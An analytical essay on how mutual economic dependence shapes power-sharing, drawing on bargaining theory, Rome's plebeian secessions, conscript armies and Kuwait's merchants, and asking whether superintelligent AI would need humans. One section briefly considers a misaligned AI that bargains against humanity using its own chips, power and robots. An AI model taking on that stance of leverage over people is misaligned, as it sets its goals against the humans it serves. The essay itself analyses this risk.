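# Mutual economic dependence in power-sharing, and whether superintelligent AI would need humans

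## How being needed gives a group bargaining power

Groups that could have fought each other for control of a state have often shared it instead. One economic explanation is that each group supplied something the other could not easily do without, so a break would have hurt both more than a compromise did. In *Ab urbe condita* (1912 translation), the Roman historian Livy attributes an ancient version of this idea to Menenius Agrippa, whom the senate sent to talk to the plebeians, Rome's common citizens, after they had walked out of the city. Agrippa told them a fable in which the other parts of the body resented the belly because it seemed to do nothing but enjoy the food they worked for. The hands refused to carry food to the mouth, the mouth refused to take it and the teeth refused to chew. They meant to starve the belly into giving way, but they wasted away with it, because the belly had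 been nourishing them through the blood.

Agrippa meant the fable to persuade the plebeians to come home, and in it only the limbs learn that they need the other side. In Livy's account, though, the senators were the frightened party. They asked what would happen if a foreign war broke out while the plebeians were away, and the plebeians settled only on terms that gave them their own magistrates. The fable also assumes that the limbs cannot be replaced, whereas a ruling class can sometimes hire other workers.

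A power-sharing settlement is a written or customary arrangement that gives two or more groups a guaranteed part in government or a veto over it. Some are elaborate. In Belgium, as Knappskog describes in *Consociationalism* (2001), three quarters of either language group in parliament can suspend a bill for a month and send it back to the government. Others are little more than a custom that the ruler consults certain families before deciding. Groups also need different things from each other, such as soldiers in early Rome, taxes in Kuwait before oil, access to markets, or labor. The group that supplies these things usually needs something in return, such as protection, land, wages or a buyer.

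A group that a ruler needs could ask for a better price. It also has reason to ask for a part in government, because the ruler can cut a wage or cancel a tax concession once the need has passed. An office or a veto is harder to take back, though how much harder is a historical question.

### A bargain over 100 units

Suppose rulers and workers can together produce 100 units a year. The rulers supply land and order, and the workers supply labor. How they divide the 100 depends on what each would have without a deal, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point. Without a deal, the rulers could get 20 by working the estates with whatever labor they could find, and the workers could get 10 by farming poor land in the hills. Cooperation is then worth 70 more than separation (100 − 20 − 10). If the two sides split that surplus equally, each gets its disagreement point plus 35, so the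 rulers take 55 and the workers 45.

The equal split is an assumption, but it matches the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. In that solution, the parties choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains, each measured from the disagreement point. Here that product is 35 × 35, or 1,225. Giving the workers 40 instead of 45 would lower it to 30 × 40, or 1,200. A side that is more patient, or better able to commit itself, may get more than half of the surplus, but neither side will accept less than its disagreement point.

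Now let the rulers find better and better substitutes for these workers, such as migrants or machines, and change nothing else.

| Rulers' disagreement point | Workers' disagreement point | Surplus | Rulers get | Workers get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 70 | 55 | 45 |
| 40 | 10 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| 60 | 10 | 30 | 75 | 25 |
| 80 | 10 | 10 | 85 | 15 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 10 |

The workers do the same work in every row and the total stays at 100, but their share falls as the rulers' substitute improves, even if neither side threatens or dislikes the other. The workers' share is half of (100 − the rulers' disagreement point + the workers' own), so each unit of improvement in the substitute reduces it by half a unit. By the last row there is no surplus left to divide, and the workers get the 10 they could have had in the hills. If the substitute improves any further, the rulers do better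 alone and no bargain is possible.

By the same formula, the workers get more if their own alternative improves. With 30 to fall back on instead of 10, they would get 55 in the first row. Even a poor alternative can matter if it is no worse than the present. In Plutarch's *Life of Coriolanus*, the departing plebeians cry out that any part of Italy would give them air, water and a place of burial, and that Rome gives them nothing more. People whose terms have sunk that low lose nothing by walking out, but a walkout is a strong move only while the rulers still need them.

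A group's disagreement point is not guaranteed, because the other side may be able to lower it. If the rulers can also chase the workers out of the hills, the workers' fallback drops from 10 to 0 and their share in the first row drops from 45 to 40, although the rulers need them as much as before. Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* that nothing in bargaining theory ties the disagreement point to what a party had before the two sides met. A peaceful, voluntary deal can therefore leave the weaker party worse off than if it had never met the stronger one.

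### Power as the other side's dependence

*Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), by the sociologist Richard Emerson, gives the best-known form of the general rule: the power of A over B equals the dependence of B on A (P<sub>ab</sub> = D<sub>ba</sub>). Power here means the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. B's dependence rises with how much B wants what A controls, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere, counting the effort and expense of switching. Emerson was objecting to describing power as something a person or group simply has, because "X is powerful" means little without saying over whom.

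He gives the example of two children who have only each other to play with, so they take turns. A third child moves in nearby and befriends one of them. The child with only one playmate hasn't changed, but now gets refused more often and agrees to more, and the child with two playmates slowly comes to dominate.

The phrase "mutual dependence" covers two quantities that Emerson distinguished. The average of the two sides' dependence, which he called cohesion, measures how tightly the relation holds them together. The difference in their dependence measures which side has the advantage. In the bargain over 100 units, the rulers first get 55 and the workers 45, and each side would lose 35 by breaking off. When the rulers' substitute improves from 20 to 40, they would lose only 15, while the workers would still lose 35. That gap of 20 is the rulers' advantage, and it lasts until the terms move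 to 65 and 35, when each side would lose 25. The relation is then balanced again, but the workers get less and cohesion has fallen from 35 to 25.

The weaker side can respond by learning to want the thing less or by finding another source. It can also make the stronger side value the relationship more, which Emerson thought people usually do by granting status. Or it can cut off the stronger side's alternatives, typically by forming a coalition. He read Marx's call to the workers of the world as a proposal to form one. In his scheme, changing one's values so that the demands hurt less eases the pain but doesn't reduce the imbalance.

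Emerson wanted the rule to cover everything from playmates to nations, but he based it mainly on research into small groups. He reported two experiments on conformity, in which people conformed more when they cared more about belonging to a group and less when other groups would accept them. Those results fit the rule, but they don't show that it explains constitutions.

The economist Albert Hirschman had reached a similar conclusion about nations in 1945, in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*. Trade can benefit both countries and still give power to the one that needs it less, because either government can threaten to stop it and stopping would hurt the other country more. If trade between a large country and a small one made up 40 percent of the small country's commerce and 2 percent of the large one's, both would lose if it stopped, but only the small country would face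 a crisis. So mutual need is not enough to protect the weaker party, and much depends on how evenly the two sides need each other.

### When need turns into leverage

Three conditions should hold for a group to gain a political position from what it supplies. The other side must need the supply and have no good substitute for it, and the group must be able to withhold it.

Being needed gives a group bargaining power only if the group can withhold what it supplies. Planters depended heavily on the labor of enslaved workers, but those workers had no share in government because force kept them from leaving or stopping work. Even free people may find it hard to withhold what they supply, because they have to act together and feed themselves while they wait.

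Acting together can also keep workers from being used as substitutes for one another. A ruler who needs labor in general may not need any particular laborer. Suppose two identical groups of workers could each do the job in the example above and the rulers need only one of them. Each group can undercut the other until the winner works for 10, the same result as in the bottom row of the table, even without any machines. Mohseni proves a version of this for AI and its human suppliers. If the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each gets only its disagreement payoff, however great the need. A supplier is protected by a chokepoint, which is a needed input that the other party can get only from one supplier or from suppliers acting together. Replaceable people can create a chokepoint by acting together, as in a union, a guild or an army that marches out as a body.

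### Other reasons why settlements last

Groups may share power for reasons other than mutual dependence. They may fear a common enemy, be unable to defeat each other militarily, be following tradition, or feel loyal to the same country.

The political scientist Arend Lijphart spent decades on the conditions that favor power-sharing in divided democracies, which he called consociational. His final list dates from 1985 and has nine entries, which Knappskog sets beside an earlier list from 1977:

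- no group with a majority
- groups of equal size
- a small number of groups
- a small population
- external threats
- overarching loyalties
- socio-economic equality
- geographical concentration of the groups
- traditions of accommodation

The list includes three of the rival explanations, but not military stalemate or economic dependence between the groups. The nearest entry is socio-economic equality, but two groups can be equally rich and have no dealings with each other. The 1977 list even includes isolation between the groups as a helpful condition, on the ground that people who seldom meet are less likely to clash, and isolated groups will generally trade less.

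This is a real gap between the theory of dependence and the best-known theory of power-sharing, but it is only weak evidence against dependence. Lijphart recalls in *The Evolution of Consociational Theory and Consociational Practices, 1965-2000* (2002) that he and most of the theory's other founders based it on the Netherlands, Belgium, Switzerland, Austria and Lebanon. Within each of the four European countries, the groups already shared a modern national economy, so dependence may have varied too little among these countries to stand out as a cause. The list is also imprecise. Lijphart gives most weight to the absence of a majority and to rough equality, says that traditions of accommodation are neither necessary nor sufficient, and concedes that he never managed to measure the key concepts precisely. Knappskog observes that Belgium, Lijphart's model case, does no better on the 1985 list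 than South Africa did.

Timing offers a better way to distinguish the explanations. If a settlement depended on one group needing another, it should weaken when a substitute arrives, even if customs and loyalties are unchanged, whereas a settlement based on habit should survive. An outside threat is harder to separate from dependence, because war is what makes a state need soldiers. Peace alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because a divided country can also be peaceful when one group firmly controls the rest. Lijphart accepted that point from his critic Ian Lustick, and added that such control may not last. It kept Northern Ireland peaceful for four decades, until violence broke out in the late 1960s.

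Military stalemate depends on a different kind of leverage, the ability to do damage. In the last row of the table, the rulers have 90 without the workers, and the workers get 10. If the workers could do 40 units of damage in a fight, at no loss to themselves, the rulers' disagreement point would fall to 50 and the workers' share would rise to 30. The workers would get the increase for keeping the peace, not for their labor. A group that nobody needs may still hold a share of power as long as it can do enough damage for the other side to notice.

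### Humans, AI systems and the owners of AI

Superintelligent AI means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every task. The term doesn't specify what such a system would aim at or whose orders it would follow, so the question of whether it would need humans covers two different bargains.

In one of them, the AI is one party and humanity is the other. The AI acts on goals that may differ from the ones its makers intended, in which case researchers call it misaligned. Its disagreement point is whatever it could achieve with its own chips, power stations and robots if people stopped cooperating. Mohseni argues that once AI is far more capable than humans, mutual need cannot replace AI that cares about human welfare.

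In the other bargain, the AI obeys its owners. As Mohseni notes, everyone else must then bargain with the people who control the AI. The owners can use AI in place of other people's work, as the rulers described above used migrants or machinery. Solving the problem of misaligned goals would not improve most people's position in this bargain. But the owners are human, and may have to answer to relatives, voters and their own consciences.

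The two bargains can also favor different people. An engineer who keeps a chip factory running might have leverage over an AI system or its owners while a retired teacher has none over either. The teacher would then depend on what the engineer chose to ask for.

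## Rome's plebeians and the need for soldiers

In the early Roman Republic, a small group of families called the patricians held nearly all the high offices and priesthoods. All other citizens, including some rich ones, were plebeians. In the traditional account, the two groups' struggle over debt, office and law began in 494 BC, when plebeian soldiers left the city in protest. It ended in 287 BC with the Lex Hortensia, which made resolutions passed by the plebeians alone, called plebiscites, binding on every citizen.

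Rome had no professional army in this period. Men who owned land served for a campaign and then went home to their farms, and the landless rowed in the fleet. *Political Cohesion and Fiscal Systems in the Roman Republic* (Tan 2022) cites an estimate that only about 14 percent of citizens in later centuries owned no land, so most families could expect to send someone to the army. Rome went to war almost every year, and the patricians were far too few to fight alone.

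Military service could ruin a small farmer, who had to borrow to get through the year and could fall into bondage to his creditor if he failed to repay. Livy reports that debtors complained that they fought abroad for liberty and empire while their fellow citizens enslaved them at home, and that they felt freer in war than in peace.

### A strike by soldiers

In Livy's account of 494 BC, the senate tried to prevent trouble by sending the legions out of the city, on the pretext that a neighboring people, the Aequi, had gone back to war. The soldiers had sworn to obey the consuls, the two annual heads of state. Livy writes that they first thought of killing the consuls to release themselves from the oath. Someone told them that a crime could not release them from a religious obligation, so they marched to a hill three miles away, the Sacred Mount, and fortified a camp. They took only the food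 they needed and attacked nobody.

It had unusual advantages as a strike. The senate had already organized these men into units with officers and supplies, so they could act together at once, and Rome could not replace them quickly. According to the nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen, whose history Ellopos reproduces, they also had somewhere to go and threatened to found a new plebeian city on some of Rome's most fertile land. That would have improved what the plebeians could expect without a deal and worsened what the senate could expect.

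But these strikers were armed. Livy says the patricians feared both a foreign attack and the plebeians who had stayed in the city. The senate may have given way partly because it needed soldiers and partly because it feared them, and we can't separate the two motives using his account.

The plebeians came home with their own magistrates, the tribunes of the plebs. No patrician could hold the office. The tribunes could protect a citizen against the consuls, and anyone who harmed a tribune fell under a curse that made him an outlaw. Later tribunes extended this right of protection into a veto over laws, elections and decrees of the senate.

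Ancient writers describe several more confrontations of this kind, though they disagree about the number.

| Year (BC) | Stated grievance | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 494 | Debt | Army camps on the Sacred Mount | Tribunes of the plebs |
| 449 | Tyranny of a ten-man board | Troops occupy the Aventine hill, then the Sacred Mount | Tribunes, consuls and the right of appeal restored |
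| 385–384 | Debt | Marcus Manlius, a patrician, takes up the debtors' cause | Manlius dies; no reform |
| 342 | Disputed, probably debt | Soldiers march from Campania toward Rome | Laws on debt and on plebeian access to the consulship |
| 287 | Debt | Plebeians gather on the Janiculum hill | Lex Hortensia |

### How far to trust the story

The main sources, Livy and the Greek historian Dionysius of Halicarnassus, wrote in the late first century BC, more than 450 years after the first secession. They relied on earlier Roman historians who also lived long after the events. In the generations just before Livy, disputes over land, debt and the hardships of peasant soldiers had divided Rome violently, and writers could model their accounts of the distant past on those disputes.

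Koptev (2018), in *The Making of plebeian secessions in Roman historiography*, argues that the secessions may be a literary invention. He points out that the same ruined veteran appears in accounts of 494, 385 and 326 BC, appealing to the crowd in the Forum. He suspects that later writers turned records of a peaceful event into a political struggle. The event may have been the annual festival on the Alban Mount, to which new consuls led soldiers and large crowds out of the city, or the departure of settlers for a new colony.

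His main argument is that what the plebeians won doesn't match what they were protesting. They walked out over debt in 494 BC and came back with tribunes, who could not rescue a debtor from his creditor. The tribunes' powers also ended a mile outside the city, and the army served beyond that limit. Debt bondage ended only with a law of the late fourth century, which was passed without a secession. The mismatch is weaker evidence than it looks, because the plebeians may have thought an office was safer than a promise of relief. It is still odd that indebted soldiers settled for an office that could help them with neither debt nor military discipline.

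Koptev is more skeptical than most historians, who accept some of the tradition but doubt its details. The institutions are much better established than the stories about their origin. Tribunes existed, plebeians became consuls, and plebiscites bound the whole citizen body. Rome is therefore good evidence that an excluded majority gained a secured part in government, but weaker evidence that it did so by refusing to fight.

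### Paying for the army

Plebeians also had money to withhold. In 406 BC, by the traditional date, Rome began to pay its infantry out of tributum, a tax on citizens' property. The rate was low, perhaps 0.2 to 0.46 percent of a family's property. Rome had no coinage yet and hardly any officials, so rich landowners in each district paid the soldiers from their own estates, then reimbursed themselves by collecting the tax from their neighbors. Many of these landowners must have been plebeians.

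Tan argues that the patricians had thereby given rich plebeians a veto over war. Plebeian leaders blocked the tax in 401 BC, during a war with the nearby city of Veii. No plebeian had held high office since 422, but four of the six commanders for 400 were plebeians, as were five of the six for 399. Another boycott in 396 coincided with five plebeian commanders. Plebeians gained regular access to the consulship in 366 and a permanent guarantee of it in 342.

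This sequence fits the theory of dependence better than the secessions do, because the result matches the demand and follows it within a year. It too comes from Livy, and Tan concedes that nobody can know how good Livy's information was. The gains were uneven, since the people who won command of armies were the ones who ran the tax, and command was of little use to a small farmer in debt.

### When Rome stopped taxing its citizens

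Rome suspended tributum in 167 BC, after the conquest of Macedon had filled the treasury. After that, the state relied mainly on payments from its provinces and on customs and sales taxes. *Taxing Wealth in the Just City* dates the suspension of tributum from 167 to 43 BC, when the Republic was collapsing.

In the earlier *Competition Between Public and Private Revenues in Roman Social and Political History* (2011), Tan describes the untaxed citizens as effectively disenfranchised because, although they could still vote, they had no payment to withhold when aristocrats enriched themselves at public expense. The historian Nathan Rosenstein likewise holds that the state's dependence on the tax had given moderately prosperous citizens substantial power until its collection ended. In 133 and 121 BC, senators and their followers killed two reforming tribunes, the brothers Tiberius and Gaius Gracchus,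 along with thousands of their supporters. Tan suggests that a ruling class that no longer needed citizens' money was freer to take a harder line.

The timing only loosely supports this explanation, since 34 years passed between the end of the tax and the first of these killings. Concentrated wealth could also explain them. The conquests that made the tax unnecessary also made a few families enormously rich, and that wealth could have destabilized politics even if every citizen had kept paying. The state also still needed citizens as soldiers after the tax ended, and tribunes jailed the consuls in disputes over the draft in 151 and 138 BC.

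In 107 BC the general Gaius Marius weakened this remaining hold by enlisting volunteers without regard to property, most of them poor. Rome went on conscripting men through the following decades, so the change from a citizen militia to a professional army was less abrupt than older histories suggest. But volunteers could replace farmers who were unwilling to serve, and they looked to their commander for land when they were discharged. Soldiers still had leverage. In 88 BC the general Sulla led an army into Rome, and commanders then competed for troops with promises of pay and farms. Those soldiers bargained with their generals for their own benefit, whereas the soldiers in Livy's story had brought back an office that also served civilians.

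The old rights formally survived for a long time. Citizens were still electing tribunes and passing plebiscites when Julius Caesar invaded Italy in 49 BC, 118 years after the tax ended, and they continued to do so for some time afterward. Augustus, the first emperor, took the powers of a tribune for himself in 23 BC. An emperor who held these powers had no reason to fear the tribunate, so he did not need to abolish it. Augustus's successor, Tiberius, moved the election of magistrates from the people to the senate.

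### Railroads, missiles and the size of armies

Rome is a single case with poor records, so the conscript armies of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, which offer many well-documented cases, are also useful evidence. In 1954 the sociologist Stanislav Andreski introduced the usual measure, the military participation ratio, which is roughly the number of people serving in the military divided by the total population. France's ratio was about 2.7 percent in 1794, when it had 732,474 soldiers, and over 15 percent in World War I, when it had more than five million. Andreski argued that social inequality tends to shrink when war requires a large share of the population and to grow when a few specialists are enough.

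Andreski's reasoning was more about force than dependence. In the passages quoted in the History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), he traces social structure to the distribution of "the ability to use violence." A state that arms its peasants also gives them the means to rebel. Andreski also saw that an army's size alone was not decisive, because a state can use a large army under strict command to hold a population down.

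The ratio rose and fell mostly for technical reasons. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2014, collected army sizes for thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They compared 443 country-years of war, allowing for fixed differences between countries, and looked for jumps at three dates:

- **1789**, the French Revolution, which many scholars credit with inventing the nation in arms. Neither army size nor the share of the population mobilized changed significantly.
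- **1859**, the first major military use of railroads. Armies grew by about two million men on average, and the share mobilized rose by 2.1 percentage points.
- **1970**, when modern cruise missiles were arriving. Armies shrank by about 1.2 million, and the share mobilized fell by 2.0 points.

Before railroads, an army of a million would have stripped the land of food and starved. In the statistical model, each additional thousand kilometers of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime, and once the researchers included track, the jump at 1859 was no longer statistically significant. Britain's military growth is consistent with this explanation. Between 1813 and 1917, its navy, which railroads could not carry into battle, grew by a little over 150 percent, while its army grew by 1,231 percent.

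The evidence on missiles is weaker. Great powers have fought few wars since 1970, and the link disappears if the two world wars are left out. Nuclear weapons arrived in the same decades and explain the data about as well. For the question of dependence, the fact that weapons replaced the mass army matters more than which weapon did it. Governments came to need millions of men, and later stopped needing them, for reasons that had little to do with whether those men could vote.

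### What conscripts got in return

If being needed brings political rights, countries should have extended the vote when they were drafting men to fight. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 1,371 country-years in which some men still lacked the vote. The data included 47 extensions of the vote to new classes of men. In a country without conscription, the chance of an extension in a given year was about 1.5 percent, in war or peace. With conscription, it was 2.3 percent in peacetime and 11.9 percent in wartime.

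They used the same data to ask whether rulers were rewarding service or trying to prevent a revolt. Armed men are most dangerous to their own government just after a war, when they are no longer busy fighting, and a frightened ruler might then concede more than the vote. Conscription raised the chance that the vote would be extended to more men, mainly during the fighting, but it did not raise the chance of a transition to democracy, even just after a war. This looks more like a reward for service. With only 47 extensions of the vote, the wartime result must rest on few cases, although it remained when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between countries.

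Military service did not bring rights to everyone who served. Levy (2012), in *Rewarding Sacrifice*, calls the missing step convertibility, a group's ability to turn its standing in the army into standing in civilian life. Black Americans fought in the world wars in a segregated army, whose treatment of them helped keep their position in civilian society low. The United States needed soldiers, but it could draft Black men without first giving them an equal vote.

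Conscripts also gained from taxes on the rich. *The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2010) argues that mass mobilization led people to demand that the wealthy carry more of the burden of war, on the grounds that a state able to conscript the labor of the poor could also conscript the money of the rich. According to Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, countries that mobilized for World War I adopted top income tax rates above 70 percent during the war or just after it. Some top rates exceeded 90 percent in World War II.

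In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) compared how inheritance taxes changed in countries that mobilized for war or widened the vote with how they changed in countries that did not. They found very strong evidence that mobilization raised these taxes, and little evidence for the obvious rival explanation that newly enfranchised poor voters raised them.

Other researchers accept that taxes surged but question the explanation. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, argue from a panel of up to 18 countries that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the resources to prevent it. The rich expect to lose wealth in a war and want lower taxes, so the outcome depends on both their strength and what the soldiers are owed. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, objects that comparing national tax rates cannot establish why taxes rose,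 because it doesn't show whether the people who bore the losses were the ones who demanded the taxes.

### After the draft ended

Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973. Neither country took the vote away from men it no longer drafted. Americans aged 18 to 20 gained the vote in 1971, while the draft was sending men their age to Vietnam, and have kept it since.

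The top British tax rate on earned income did fall, from about 89 percent in 1960 to 40 percent by 1988. The top American federal rate fell from 91 percent in 1963 to 28 percent in 1988, and it is now 37. But the timing doesn't closely match the end of the draft. Congress had cut the American rate to 70 percent by 1965, eight years before the draft ended, and then left it there until the early 1980s. Britain kept its rate above 80 percent for most of the two decades after its last call-up. EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's later book, reports their explanation that the argument for compensation lost force as memories of the world wars faded. That would account for the delay, but so would the greater ease of moving money abroad or the change in economic thinking in the 1970s.

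The vote survived while the high tax rates did not, which fits the idea that a political right is harder to take back than a financial concession. A legislature can change a tax rate in any budget, but if it tries to take away the vote, the people who hold it can vote against the legislators responsible. Yet keeping the vote did not preserve everything that military service had helped to win. Top tax rates fell by half or more, often under governments that those same voters had elected.

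It is harder to say whether the vote continued to depend on the need for soldiers. Ingesson and colleagues found that democracies without conscription were no more likely to collapse or suffer coups than democracies with it, so democracy does not seem to require a draft. Women's suffrage also suggests this, since most women gained the vote without ever being liable to the draft, though in Britain their work for the war effort helped them get it in 1918.

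But Britain and the United States still needed ordinary people after they stopped drafting them. Most government revenue came from those people's earnings and spending, and both economies ran on their work. A general strike or widespread refusal to pay taxes would have badly hurt either government in 1975. The vote may therefore have survived the end of the draft because rights sustain themselves, or because these governments still depended on their citizens.

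Any political effects may also take a long time to appear. Roman citizens kept their assemblies and tribunes for more than a century after the state stopped taxing them. The American draft ended 53 years ago, and an observer in Rome 53 years after the tax ended, in 114 BC, would have found both institutions still working. A cleaner test would be a government that stopped needing its subjects' money while they still had a political position to lose. Kuwait's rulers came close to that when oil replaced the merchants' taxes.

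## Kuwait's merchants before and after oil

A ruler who needs taxes has a reason to listen to the people who pay them, and a stronger reason if those people could take their wealth elsewhere. Bates and Lien (1985) model this argument formally in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*. In their model, a government that wants revenue may adopt policies that taxpayers like so that they pay more willingly, and taxpayers gain more from this bargain when their assets are more mobile.

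Suppose a king taxes a landowner and a wool merchant at 30 percent, and each has property worth 100. The landowner cannot move his land, so the king collects 30 from him even if he opposes the king's wars. The merchant ships half his wool abroad before the tax collector arrives, so the king collects only 15 from him. If the king gives up a war that the merchant dislikes, the merchant keeps 90 in the country and the king collects 27. The king therefore gains 12 by giving way to the merchant, but would gain no revenue by giving way to the landowner.

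Bates and Lien took the idea from the rise of parliaments in western Europe, with England as the main example. English kings came to rely on taxes on wool and other movable property. Because owners could hide this property or send it away, the kings benefited from seeking their consent.

In *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, Boucoyannis (2015) argues that this gets English history backwards. Kings ordered nobles to attend Parliament as a duty that came with holding land from the Crown. They also ordered towns and counties to send representatives with full power to bind the people at home, and only a strong king could enforce such orders. In France, local groups had enough autonomy to bargain hard over taxes, and representation never became the way the whole country was governed.

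Boucoyannis finds in *Medieval Institutions* that taxes accounted for at most a third of the English Parliament's meetings before 1350, and for only 15 percent in the two decades before 1295. Parliament met more regularly than its French counterpart because it was also a high court, and demand for justice was constant. English kings were already raising two to three times as much revenue as French kings, and had confiscated land from at least 44 percent of their nobles before Parliament emerged.

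This is good evidence against the idea that kings who needed money created Parliament by trading seats for it. But Boucoyannis allows that bargaining can matter once an assembly exists, and her account leads to a similar prediction about oil. She argues that powerful people organize to control a ruler because he is already taxing them effectively, so they lose their reason to organize if oil revenue means he no longer has to tax them. In the bargaining account, the ruler no longer has a reason to listen to them because he doesn't need their money.

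### Merchants who could sail away

Before oil, Kuwait was a port of traders and pearl divers at the head of the Persian Gulf. The al-Sabah family had ruled it since the eighteenth century, and Kuwaitis commonly say that the founding families chose the al-Sabah from among themselves. The rulers had little income of their own and relied on the merchants for duties, gifts and loans. In *Kuwait on the eve of oil*, a chapter of her history of Kuwait and Qatar, Crystal (1990) explains that the merchants had no formal office but could put their views to the ruler through marriage ties and the majlis, the gathering where he receives visitors.

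This informal voice did not always restrain the ruler. *The Origins of Kuwait's National Assembly* (Herb, 2016) describes how Mubarak al-Sabah, who ruled from 1896 to 1915, built a customs house and began to levy taxes where earlier rulers had asked for contributions. The merchants were still paying for the state, but they could no longer refuse. Mubarak also had income from pearling and from date plantations in Iraq. A British official who surveyed the Gulf in those years called his rule "personal and absolute."

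They could still leave, and around 1910 several of the richest pearl merchants did. They responded to Mubarak's demands by sailing to Bahrain with their boats and crews, and he had to make concessions to get them back. Bates and Lien would expect this, because a pearling fleet is a highly mobile form of wealth. But the concessions were financial, and Mubarak gave the merchants no seat in government.

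The merchants asked for a council in 1921, after the death of Salim al-Mubarak, the second ruler to follow Mubarak. The new ruler, Ahmad al-Jabir, agreed to one, but it soon stopped meeting. By the 1930s the pearl trade had collapsed and the ruling family was quarreling. In 1938 the merchants demanded an elected legislative council. The local British agent and most of the ruler's relatives supported them, and Ahmad had to accept it. The British *Administration Report of the Persian Gulf for the Year 1938* attributed the trouble to "an attack of infantile democracy," brought on partly by the radio and the arrival of the oil company.

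The council lasted only months. Britain withdrew its support when the council tried to take control of the oil revenues, which at that point were the company's payments for the right to drill. The ruler's relatives then helped him close the council in 1939, and in return they took over most of the posts in the new bureaucracy.

Crystal writes that the merchants were at the peak of their influence when oil arrived and changed the pattern of politics. But Kuwait exported no oil until 1946, seven years after the ruler had shut their council. The merchants therefore lost to a united ruling family with British backing before the ruler had enough money to buy them off. Oil is a better explanation for why they didn't challenge the family again than for this defeat.

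### Why the ruler paid them

From the late 1940s, oil income far exceeded anything the merchants had contributed. Crystal (1990), in *State formation and oil*, describes what followed as a tacit deal, "a trade of wealth for formal power." The merchants withdrew from formal politics, and the rulers made them rich. The state bought their land at inflated prices and awarded them contracts. It reserved import agencies and majority stakes in companies for Kuwaitis, and the ruling family largely left commerce to them.

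The bargain over 100 units implies that the merchants should have moved toward their disagreement point once the ruler no longer needed their money. One reason they didn't is that robbing them would have gained him so little. Suppose oil brings a ruler 1,000 a year and the merchants earn 50. Taking all 50 would raise his income by 5 percent. If it also raised his chance of losing the throne that year by ten percentage points, his expected loss would be 100, twice the gain. Even paying the merchants another 20 to stay content would leave him better off than taking their income.

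The merchants could plausibly cause that much trouble. They had forced a council on the ruler within living memory, they had relatives throughout Kuwaiti society, and Arab nationalists were looking for allies against the Gulf monarchies. They were also useful because they knew how to import the goods that Kuwaitis could suddenly afford. But little of their leverage still came from the ruler's need for their taxes. He was mostly paying them not to cause trouble, which he could afford because he had so much oil money and there were so few merchant families.

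He also replaced the merchants as allies with his own relatives, who ran the ministries, and with the wider population, which received state services (Crystal, *Kuwait after oil*, 1990). Rulers across the Gulf similarly shifted from depending on domestic groups for military protection to depending on foreign states, chiefly Britain and the United States (MERIP, *Oil, Gas and the Future of Arab Gulf Countries*, 1997).

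Some of the merchants returned to politics when the payments shrank, which is the best evidence that there had been a deal. According to the Library of Congress's Country Studies, oil prices fell in the 1980s and the ruler could no longer support the merchants as they had come to expect. In 1989 many previously quiet merchants joined a campaign to restore the parliament he had closed three years earlier.

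Not every family had kept to it. Nosova (2016), in *The merchant elite and parliamentary politics in Kuwait*, found that some merchant families had been continuously active in politics, and not always on the government's side. She attributes this mainly to Kuwait's partly parliamentary system, which gave them a place to act politically. Under the simplest theory of rentier states, which live mainly on income from sources such as oil sales, Kuwait should not have had such a parliament.

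### A parliament without taxpayers

Kuwait's 1962 constitution created a National Assembly whose elected members can remove a minister by majority vote. No other Gulf monarchy has given its citizens that power. Kuwaitis paid no income tax, so the Assembly was not part of a bargain over revenue.

Herb also doubts that Kuwait's strong merchant class was the cause of its strong parliament. Crystal compared Kuwait with Qatar, where the merchants were few and weak. Herb adds Bahrain and Dubai, which also had many merchants. A British gazetteer from the 1900s recorded 65 steamer visits to Manama in Bahrain, 50 to Dubai and 34 to Kuwait. All three places had movements for a council in 1938, but only Kuwait later got a strong parliament.

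Herb attributes the emir's decision to hold elections to the threat from Iraq. Kuwait became independent on June 19, 1961, and within a week the Iraqi prime minister, Abd al-Karim Qasim, claimed it as Iraqi territory. The Soviet Union blocked Kuwait's admission to the United Nations. Kuwait could not defend itself, and its enemies described it as little more than a family with a patch of oil-rich land. In July the emir, Abdullah Salim, sent a delegation around the Arab capitals, and in Cairo its merchant members spoke for it to show that the al-Sabah had support at home. On its return, the delegation recommended giving Kuwaitis a part in government to deprive Kuwait's critics of an argument. In August the emir began preparing elections to a constitutional convention.

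The threat doesn't explain every detail. Four of the five men who drafted the constitution were merchants, and the fifth was the emir's son, Sheikh Saad. Saad wanted to require a two-thirds vote to remove a minister, which would have made removal much harder, but the emir overruled him. A less liberal emir might have conceded less under the same threat.

So the al-Sabah still needed their subjects' visible consent. It was hard to replace, since neither oil money nor foreign troops could show that Kuwait was a nation that wanted its rulers. If that need produced the Assembly, we would expect the rulers to have treated the Assembly worse whenever the need eased, and they often did.

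| Year | What happened to the Assembly | Outside pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | First election | Iraq still claims Kuwait |
| 1967 | The interior ministry steals the vote in at least one district | Iraq has dropped its objection for now |
| 1976 | The emir closes it | Saudi Arabia dislikes Kuwait's open politics |
| 1981 | It reopens | Revolution in Iran, then war between Iran and Iraq |
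| 1986 | The emir closes it again | The war continues nearby |
| 1990 | The emir creates a weaker council | Iraq invades weeks after the council's election |
| 1992 | The Assembly returns | Kuwait has relied on a US-led coalition for its liberation |

The closure in 1986 doesn't fit, because Iranian troops had just captured Iraqi territory close to Kuwait's border. Domestic politics seems to have mattered more that year, when the Assembly was pursuing members of the ruling family over a stock market crash. The Assembly's return in 1992 is the clearest case. During the occupation, opposition leaders met the exiled ruling family in Jeddah and offered their support in return for a promise to restore the constitution. The American government, which had spoken of democracy in the Gulf when it justified the war, also wanted the Assembly back.

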